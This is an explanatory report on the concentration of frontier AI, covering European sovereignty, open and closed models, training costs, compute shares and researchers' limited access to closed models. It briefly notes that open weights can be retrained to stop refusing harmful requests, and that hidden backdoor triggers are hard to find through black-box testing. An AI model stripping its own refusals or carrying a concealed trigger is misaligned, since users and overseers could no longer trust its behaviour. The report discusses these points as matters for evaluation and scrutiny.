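# How the concentration of frontier AI affects open science, democratic control and European AI strategy

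## What frontier models are and what Europe means by sovereignty

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and most of the world can use the best ones only as a service run by someone else. Scientists can study these models only as far as their owners allow. Elected governments have to direct systems that private firms design and operate. Europe builds little at this level and relies on foreign companies for a technology that its ministries, hospitals and factories use more every year. How much does this matter for science, democracy and Europe, and what could Europeans do about it?

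European politicians tend to answer the last part with the word "sovereignty", which covers several different aims. Knowing what happens when someone in Europe uses an American model makes these aims easier to tell apart.

### One request, from Lisbon to Virginia

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, the software adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips that run for weeks or months. Further rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer confirms are correct. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has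 that file and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it is the part that users see. Suppose an official at a ministry in Lisbon uses an American model to summarise a long planning application. The official pastes the text into an app, perhaps one from a Portuguese software firm. The app adds its own instructions and a secret key that identifies the customer, then sends everything to the model developer's API, the interface through which other software reaches the model. The request crosses the Atlantic to a data centre in, say, Virginia. Software there checks the key, may screen the text for uses that the developer forbids, and splits it into tokens. Chips with the weights in their memory then compute a probability for every possible next token, pick one, add it to the text and repeat until the summary is complete. The data centre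 sends the summary back to Lisbon but keeps the weights.

| Step | Who controls it | State with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | The ministry and the maker of its application | Portugal, under EU law |
| Admission through the API | The model developer, which issues the keys and can cancel them | United States |
| Choice of model version, filters and records kept | The model developer | United States |
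| Computing the answer | The owner of the data centre, often a large cloud company | United States |
| Using the answer | The ministry | Portugal, under EU law |

EU law does reach into the middle rows, because the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, sets duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. But a European regulator who wants something changed in Virginia has to get an American company to change it. The American government can give that company orders at home and can use export controls, laws that require permission before a technology goes to foreign persons or countries.

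Moving the computing to a data centre in Frankfurt would help less than it seems to. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation, which only requires that data stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which also covers the technology that stores and processes the data. Localisation alone does not stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data it stores. An American cloud company in Frankfurt is subject to both German and American law.

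### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The Lisbon ministry was using a closed model, which means the developer kept the weights. The ministry could send requests and read answers, but it could not look inside the model, keep a copy, or go on using a version that the developer had retired.

With an open-weight model, the ministry could download the weights and run the model on its own computers. Nobody outside the ministry would see the planning application, and no supplier could switch the model off. The ministry could also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on its own documents. The French company Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as an open-weight model on 29 October 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is aiming it at businesses that fear losing access to closed models.

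*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of Large 4 as about 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 1,050 gigabytes of memory, roughly 65 times what an ordinary 16-gigabyte laptop has. The model uses only 49 billion of them, under 5%, for any one token, because it sends each token through 4 of its 128 "experts" (separate blocks of weights) plus one that all tokens share. This greatly reduces the computation but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts. Although anyone can download the model, running it in practice requires a server full of expensive chips or a contract to use one.

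Licences also impose limits. Large 4's licence permits commercial use and modification, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model to others as a service. Maier points out that anyone who has a model's open weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and the full training code. Users can run the model but cannot find out what it was trained on, or whether its training text included the questions in a benchmark. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code and training record, so outsiders can trace a behaviour to its source and, if they can pay for the chips, repeat the training. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, applied this distinction when it assessed Mistral's previous generation, the Mistral 3 models, in December 2025.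 It credited them with filling a gap for strong European models and helping users keep data local, but found that they set no new standard for openness.

### The layers underneath, and who leads

The request from Lisbon passed through an application and a model. Both ran on cloud services, which rely on data centres and the chips inside them. A country can be strong in one of these layers and have almost nothing in the next. Singh and Sengupta note that American firms design most of the advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts the EU's share of world semiconductor production at around 10%, which includes all chips, even those in cars and washing machines. In cloud services, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022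 and has stayed there. Three American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, hold more than 70% of that market.

The same document repeats a widely used estimate that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. This figure is less informative than it looks because it combines things Europe could replace in a month with things it could not replace in ten years.

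The ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) is a convenient guide to the model layer. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When version 5 came out on 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's best model had 50. Among developers of open-weight models, the Chinese company Moonshot came next with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it had not yet released.

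Positions below the top two change within weeks. In September, Artificial Analysis placed Meta third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google. OpenAI and Google released new models in November, and Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place. As of early December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and SpaceXAI behind them in the United States and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China.

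Mistral is the only European company close to this list. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China. It had 38 points on the index as it stood in early October, behind open models from four Chinese companies. According to Maier, the finished model scored 26 on the harder tests of version 5.0.1, placing tenth of the 23 models compared. The score fell because the tests changed, even though the model had improved in the meantime. Large 4 is still some way from the frontier, although an average of test scores cannot show that a model with 26 points is less than half as useful as one with 58. The difference may not matter at all for summarising a planning application.

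Mistral claims that Large 4 is well ahead of any other open-weight model from the US or Europe. Maier notes that this comparison leaves out China, where the strongest open models come from. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, so Europe supplied two of the layers, the model and the data centres, but the 3,800 chips inside came from Nvidia, an American company.

### Three things that "sovereignty" can mean

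In the Lisbon example, a politician who says that Portugal should have "AI sovereignty" might mean legal jurisdiction, or whose law governs the request and the data in it. The politician might instead mean the practical ability to switch, so that the ministry can leave its supplier without halting its work. The demand could also be about citizens' control, which covers whether the resident who filed the planning application can find out that a model summarised it, object to a mistake and get it corrected, and whether voters have any say in the ministry's use of such a model at all.

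A ministry can have one of these without the others. If it buys from a European firm with a proprietary interface, it gains jurisdiction but may find it harder to switch suppliers than before. If it has contracts with two American firms and software that works with either, it can switch in an afternoon, but both suppliers remain under American law. The resident gains nothing from either arrangement.

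*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes most sharply between legal and operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty means jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty means "what can actually be done", which depends on whether operators can see the state of their systems, make their own decisions and carry them out across computing, networks and energy. Switching providers is one test of this. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on the subject, leaving a cloud provider requires rewriting applications for a different API, rebuilding whatever was fine-tuned, moving data, replacing the systems that check identities and monitor the service, and retraining staff. Tran argues that a state can keep full legal authority over a public service and still have no workable way to change its supplier.

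AI may make this worse. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to choose between alternatives, assess dependencies and switch where necessary. She expects a new kind of dependence as AI agents take over programming. If an agency builds its tests, instructions and stores of knowledge around one company's model, leaving that company means changing how the agency produces software as well as replacing the software it already has. Schieferdecker presents this as a concept and does not measure how often it happens.

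The European Commission proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, amend the proposals. Both must normally approve a proposal before it becomes law.

The most direct evidence comes from Mügge's *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024), which examines Commission strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act. It shows fairly clearly that EU policy puts jurisdictional independence from other AI powers ahead of citizens' sovereignty in relation to large technology companies, accepts the logic of a global AI race instead of trying to get out of it, and largely neglects its effects on people outside Europe. In *What is the point of AI made in Europe* (2024), Mügge cites the Commission's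 2020 White Paper, which declared "the race for global leadership" in AI under way, and finds hardly any criticism of the corporate motives behind AI in the strategy documents. Parliament proposed amendments on environmental damage and on people who lose out from digital change, but little of that survived in the final Act.

Other reviews reach the same conclusion, but they add less independent support than their number suggests. Tran reports Mügge's finding without retesting it, and chose the 72 works by hand. Schieferdecker relies on separate comparative research, which also found that competition with rival powers shaped European AI policy more than any alternative to that competition did. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) also notes that economic security and growth are prominent in German and EU policy. This evidence mainly concerns priorities in AI strategy and does not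 show that Europeans lack rights. EU data protection law, for example, gives individuals claims they can take to court.

The Commission has since made its own definition more explicit. Its June 2026 document defines technological sovereignty as Europe's "ability to develop, control and scale the critical technologies" on which its economy, security and society rest, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The text opens with a "global race for geoeconomic power", so it keeps the competitive framing that Mügge described. The Commission now also wants open standards that let public and private users change suppliers without prohibitive costs. Citizens appear mostly as beneficiaries. The European Commission's *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a policy brief on digital sovereignty, includes "People" among its four dimensions, but describes this dimension as digital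 literacy and empowerment and does not mention a power to stop or change a system.

There is a reasonable case for the Commission's order of priorities. Rights offer little protection against a supplier that Europe cannot replace, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Tran cites, argues that dependence can limit the EU's ability to set and defend its values. On this view European capacity has to come first, because citizens cannot control systems that are beyond the reach of European authorities. But European capacity does not by itself give citizens control. If the Lisbon ministry moved to Mistral tomorrow, EU law would govern nearly every step of the request and the money would go to Paris. A resident whose planning application the model had misread would still be no better able to find out or object, because that depends on Portuguese administrative law and on whether the ministry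 discloses its use of AI, not on the supplier.

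## Why so few organisations build frontier models

Few organisations build frontier models, mostly because training them and serving them to customers takes an enormous amount of computing capacity, or compute. The industry measures compute in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. It is expensive and scarce, and American companies own most of it. The companies that sell the best models also earn the money to buy more.

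### What a training run costs

A common approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. To predict one token, the chips perform two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each weight then takes about four more. If a model sends each token through only a few of its experts, only the weights in use count.

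The South Korean company SK Telecom has disclosed enough about its model A.X K1 to allow an estimate of its training computation. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the model uses 33 billion parameters to process each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Six times 33 billion times 10 trillion is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

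SK Telecom used Nvidia's H200 chips, which can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision it chose. At full speed the run would take some 280,000 chip-hours. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they reached 30% of their maximum, the run would take about 930,000 chip-hours. SK Telecom actually ran between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, so its chips averaged only 10% to 15% of their maximum. Anyone who estimates a competitor's costs from the formula can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

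OpenAI's cloud spending can be used to estimate the price of a chip-hour. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity grew that year from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, to about 1.7 million. If OpenAI rented an average of 1 million chips around the clock and the whole bill went on them, it paid a little under $2 each for nearly 9 billion chip-hours. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 on this measure, so at $2 an hour, renting the chips for the Korean run would have cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million, though SK Telecom bought its own. This estimate excludes salaries, data, failed experiments and later rounds of training.

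Many companies could afford five million dollars, but frontier training runs cost far more. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate trained Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 250 times as many as the Korean run. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $470 million if the chips reached 30% of their maximum speed, and $0.9 to $1.4 billion if they did no better than SK Telecom's.

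A smaller developer cannot make up for having less computing power by training for longer. SK Telecom's cluster would need about fifty years to match the training xAI did. Epoch AI finds that training runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, essentially because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can finish first.

Estimates from 2024, which still circulate, put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most expensive publicly known training run, at about $40 million, and the growth in frontier costs since 2016 at 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. This fits its other figures. Training compute grows fivefold each year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before, so costs should rise by a factor of about 3.4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows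 only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly a doubling each year. Both draw on Epoch's data, which are thin for closed models released since early 2025, so the most expensive recent runs may be missing.

A training run costs the same whether ten people use the model or a hundred million. A $470 million run costs $470 per customer for a developer with a million customers and under $5 for one with a hundred million. But the final run is a small part of what a frontier company spends. $470 million would have been about 3% of OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The rest goes on experiments, other models and inference. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A newcomer that could raise half a billion dollars for one run would still be far from able to compete.

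### Chips, power and the companies that own them

Even organisations with enough money cannot get chips immediately. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI compute. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that such conditions favour firms that can reserve capacity years in advance.

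The chips also need buildings and electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across Europe from 2013 to 2024, about a tenth of the cost of one such site. Governments were never the main funders of AI, though. American public spending on AI over the same years was $20.4 billion, while private investment in the US reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

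China has plenty of engineers and capital, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, and its own industry cannot yet replace them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Some of these companies are also investors. Microsoft has put billions into OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have into Anthropic, and the developers spend part of that money renting the investors' data centres. The developer gets chips that it could not have bought, and the cloud company gets a large, steady customer and a model to sell through its own cloud. An independent newcomer has to find the money and the chips separately.

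These ties have become less exclusive. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competing frontier developer, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

### Revenue, people and AI that helps build AI

Marciniak describes a cumulative advantage in which compute makes models better, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance more compute. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

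Investors and lenders are funding growth that revenue does not yet cover. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that few other industries would tolerate the ratio of debt to income at most frontier developers. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by five hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The spending commitments that now keep newcomers out could also cause an established company to fail if sales disappointed.

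Talent probably matters less than compute, though the evidence on talent is poorer. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Companies can afford this because they have few staff for their size. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee. But the United States has kept its lead in compute even though the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, according to HumanXAI's (2026) summary of Stanford's figures. The country still has more AI researchers and developers than any other, and many of them presumably want to work where the chips are.

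The newest cause is the use of AI in AI research. Coding agents write and test the software for experiments, so a developer with a better model can try more ideas. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices that customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That rate cannot last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The figure also measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much faster the research goes. Competitors can buy many of the same tools, but they cannot buy a developer's unreleased models or get compute at cost price. The developer's advantage will grow if the gap between unreleased models and those on sale widens.

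### How concentrated the industry is

CNAS states that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI. CNAS published its index in April 2026 but took this figure from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of chip clusters. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the figure and cite CNAS, so they all rely on one dataset, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more.

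| Measure | Date and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Location of known chip clusters | May 2025, from public records | US 74.5%, China 14.1%, EU 4.8%, Norway 1.8% (Epoch AI) |
| Countries where AI chips ended up | Since 2022, from customs and production data published in October 2026 | US 72%, China about 10% (Epoch AI) |
| Ownership of chips | End of 2025, from company disclosures and analysts' estimates | Five American hyperscalers 71%, Chinese companies just over 5% (Epoch AI) |
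| Use of chips | End of 2025, a tentative estimate from power capacity and spending | OpenAI 10–15%, the five best-equipped frontier developers together under half (Epoch AI) |

The rows differ because they classify chips by location, ownership or use. A chip in Frankfurt that belongs to Microsoft and runs an OpenAI model counts as European by location and American by ownership and use. Hyperscalers can own 71% of the chips while frontier developers use less than half, because Google and Meta also use chips to choose which advertisements and videos to show, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other firms.

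China's share depends most on how it is measured. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. The 5% figure for ownership leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Adding them to about 5% of a world total of 20 million would raise the Chinese share to around 8%, closing more than half of the gap to 10%. The American share is rising on the customs measure, reaching 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

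Europe's share is probably around 5%. The EU and Norway together had 6.6% of the known clusters in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes roughly 5% now, although Europe produces about a quarter of the world's economic output. Other figures in the forecast suggest a lower share. They put European AI data centres at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while the world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and was more than doubling its capacity annually. That implies a share of about 3%, although the list of European sites is incomplete. All these figures cover data centres on European soil, including those that American companies own.

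Models are concentrated in the same two countries. CNAS finds that, as of 30 July 2026, American and Chinese companies had developed virtually all of the top-ranked models on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, uses a broader category, notable language models from 2025, which includes many that were far behind the frontier. It lists 104 from the United States, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from the United Kingdom.

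Model quality is not proportional to compute. Stanford's researchers concluded in April that the American lead in performance had "all but evaporated", according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026). That was an overstatement, or at least it did not last. In October the best Chinese model scored 46 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 58. Still, with about a tenth of the compute, China reached about four-fifths of the best American score.

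The Brookings commentary *From open internet to open intelligence* (January 2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models capture about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Open models had the remaining 20% of usage and 4% of revenue, so customers paid about six times as much for the same amount of use when the model was closed. Revenue shares also exclude anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, because no sale takes place.

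Brookings argues that people pay six times as much for closed models because of lock-in. Applications come to depend on one provider's API, and switching is costly. The other explanation is that closed models are better and many buyers want the best. The two shares don't show which explanation is right. Brookings calls open models "increasingly comparable", but a small difference in quality can be worth a lot to a company whose programmers cost far more than the model.

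### What pulls the other way

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. Training A.X K1 on those 2 billion tokens would take one five-thousandth of the operations of its original run, by the formula above.

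Real projects need more answers and a lot of filtering, but the cost is still tiny compared with that of discovering the same abilities independently, so a frontier developer cannot keep an advantage to itself for long once it sells access. It can forbid distillation in its terms, block suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but any answer that is useful to a customer is also useful as training material. The copier still needs a decent model to start with, and someone else has to build the stronger one first. Distillation spreads existing abilities, which helps to explain why open-weight models stay some months behind closed ones.

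Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance also falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A company that needs only last year's best capabilities can buy them cheaply, often from several suppliers. But the cost of building this year's best model keeps rising, so cheap inference spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to build it.

The leading developers keep overtaking each other. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet by October 2026 its best model was at the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked Google memo from 2023, which said that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a competitor from overtaking them. That still describes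 the leaders well, but the moat has widened for everyone else, since the most expensive known training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

### Whether fierce competition disperses power

There is a serious argument that competition already disperses power. If OpenAI doubled its prices tomorrow, many customers would move to Anthropic or Google, and those with simpler needs could use an open-weight model. No developer can count on being ahead next year. *AI and Market Concentration* (von Thun, Radsch and Nie), a brief for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, describes AI as increasingly monopolised. That is hard to reconcile with the record of 2026 for models, but it fits chips better, where one company provides over 60% of the compute.

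Limited computing capacity and shared suppliers weaken this competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A rival whose chips are already busy cannot take many of OpenAI's customers, however good its model is. Marciniak adds that infrastructure can be very concentrated even when there is a variety of products, because several models can depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Google, for example, sells computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both.

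The field could also narrow. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch does not expect growth this fast to continue without a dramatic economic change, so the figures are more a warning about the direction than a forecast.

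Competition among these companies keeps prices down and quality up because customers can leave. But even perfect competition would give nobody outside the companies a say in how fast they develop more capable systems, what they let scientists inspect or which risks they accept. A developer that slowed down on its own would lose customers to those that did not. Power over these decisions therefore remains concentrated in a handful of companies, however fiercely they compete. Control over access from abroad also remains concentrated, since the American suppliers are all subject to the same government.

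## What researchers can study when models are closed

Scientists can study most frontier models only through the answers the API returns, which is enough for some research questions but not for others. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model gives men and women different career advice can send it a few thousand questions and compare the answers. Finding out why the advice differs requires access to the model's weights, and probably to its training data as well.

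### Six levels of access

Researchers often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines grey-box access as a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses the term for access to the logs and instructions of a product built on the model, with no view of the internals. Listing what a researcher can access is clearer than using these labels.

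| What the researcher has | An experiment it permits | An experiment it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API | Change the patient's sex in 1,000 medical questions and count how often the advice changes | Measure directly the chance of an answer that never appeared |
| Output probabilities | Calculate the chance of one specific, rare answer | See whether a little more training undoes the model's refusals |
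| Fine-tuning | Train the model on a narrow task and check whether it behaves differently elsewhere | Find the part of the network that changed |
| Weights | Switch off part of the network and see whether the answer changes | Find out when in training the model learned something |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | See whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually | Trace the ability to particular texts |
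| Training data | Count how often a fact occurs in the data and compare that with how well the model recalls it | Retrain without those texts, unless the researcher also has the code and enough chips |

The gap between reading answers and reading probabilities is larger than it looks. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 100,000 tries. A researcher who can only read answers has to keep asking, and the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in n tries is

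1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once reaches 95% at about 300,000 tries. If each answer is 500 tokens long and a million tokens cost $25, testing that one question costs $3,750. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) mention in *Position* that outside evaluators sometimes get API credits worth $1,000 or more, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models encourages. At these prices, $1,000 buys 80,000 tries, which give a 55% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

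If researchers can see a model's output probabilities, they may need only a few requests to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is. For example, if the answer opens with three particular tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 2%, 10% and 0.5%, multiplying the three gives a probability of one in 100,000. This estimate covers only that wording, so the true risk could be higher.

Sampling is even worse at finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that makes a model behave differently. Someone who does not know the phrase will almost never type it. *Expanding External Access* reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, and that their results depend heavily on how the evaluator words the questions.

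Researchers who have a model's weights can experiment on its internal workings. They can run the model on a question, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. With the training data, they can also check whether the model scored high on a benchmark only because it remembers the test questions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to the internals, source code and training data of frontier models as highly limited, and says that all outside access depends on the developer's discretion. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 45 were released through an API, the most common form of release. Eighty were released without their training code, and only four had open-source training code.

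### When the provider retires the model

Other scientists can repeat an experiment on a closed model only while its provider keeps the same version running. Johnson and Obradovich reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model they had used, text-davinci-003. Anyone could still inspect the study's data and code.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured eight model variants in June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of them, and requests to them now return an error with the retirement date. Ten of the fifteen models the study originally named are no longer available. The researchers also had to withdraw a finding about which families of models were accessible, because their evidence could not distinguish a fault in the model from a fault at the provider, a time limit or a mistake in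 their own software.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 71.6% of them relied on at least one model that its provider had marked for retirement, and 34.3% included at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so readers often cannot tell which version to use, even when the provider still offers a model of that name.

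These numbers have probably risen since. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' notice, less time than many journals take to review a paper. Reproducibility can fail even when a medical paper gives the exact model, version, date and prompts, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026).

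Researchers can still repeat the study on a newer model. If they get the same result, this supports the finding more strongly than an exact repeat would have. If they get a different result, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differ.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot verify which version they are testing, or whether it matches the one ordinary customers use.

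Partly for these reasons, researchers now commonly use open-weight models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency* finds that 53.6% of studies from the era of large language models use at least one. Meta's models appear in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's in 8,788 and Mistral's in 5,359. Mistral ranks third by this count, far higher than it does in rankings of capability. A laboratory that keeps a copy of the weights can rerun its experiment in ten years, if it still has suitable chips.

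### Four chips and no cloud budget

Researchers have worried since at least 2020 about the compute divide, the gap in computing capacity between large AI companies and universities or public laboratories. Marciniak cites Ahmed and Wahed, who wrote that year of the "de-democratisation" of AI research, and Besiroglu and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that the divide threatened independent scrutiny.

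The best recent figures for universities come from a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). A typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four chips running all year provide about 35,000 chip-hours. SK Telecom's training run was tiny by frontier standards but took 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. On four chips of the same kind, it would have taken 51 to 77 years.

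Four chips are also too few for the largest open-weight models. Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes, and four H100s together have 320 gigabytes of memory. Running it would take about sixteen H100s, which cost about $770 a day at $2 an hour each. A decent research grant could pay for a few weeks, but most people in the survey had no money for cloud computing.

Companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia alone. Epoch AI selects these models by hand, using criteria that include state-of-the-art performance and high citation rates. The count shows who can afford to build large models, but it leaves out new training methods and better tests, which universities can still produce cheaply.

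The evidence on whether less compute leads to less influential research is mixed. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. More compute was associated with more citations, but they found no strong correlation between compute and whether authors worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws that conclusion from papers at leading language processing conferences. Well-equipped groups also tend to be well known, which itself brings citations. Studies of published papers miss both the experiments that academics never tried because they lacked the chips and those that companies ran but did not publish.

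*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should not try. It says they should instead judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests. This is sensible, but universities need resources to act as a counterweight. Marciniak's test is whether public researchers can check companies' claims without depending on those companies, and researchers with four chips and an API account fail it.

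### Researchers who move and papers that never appear

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including many firms unconnected to frontier AI. Higher pay explains much of the shift. In 2021, the top 1% of earners made $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

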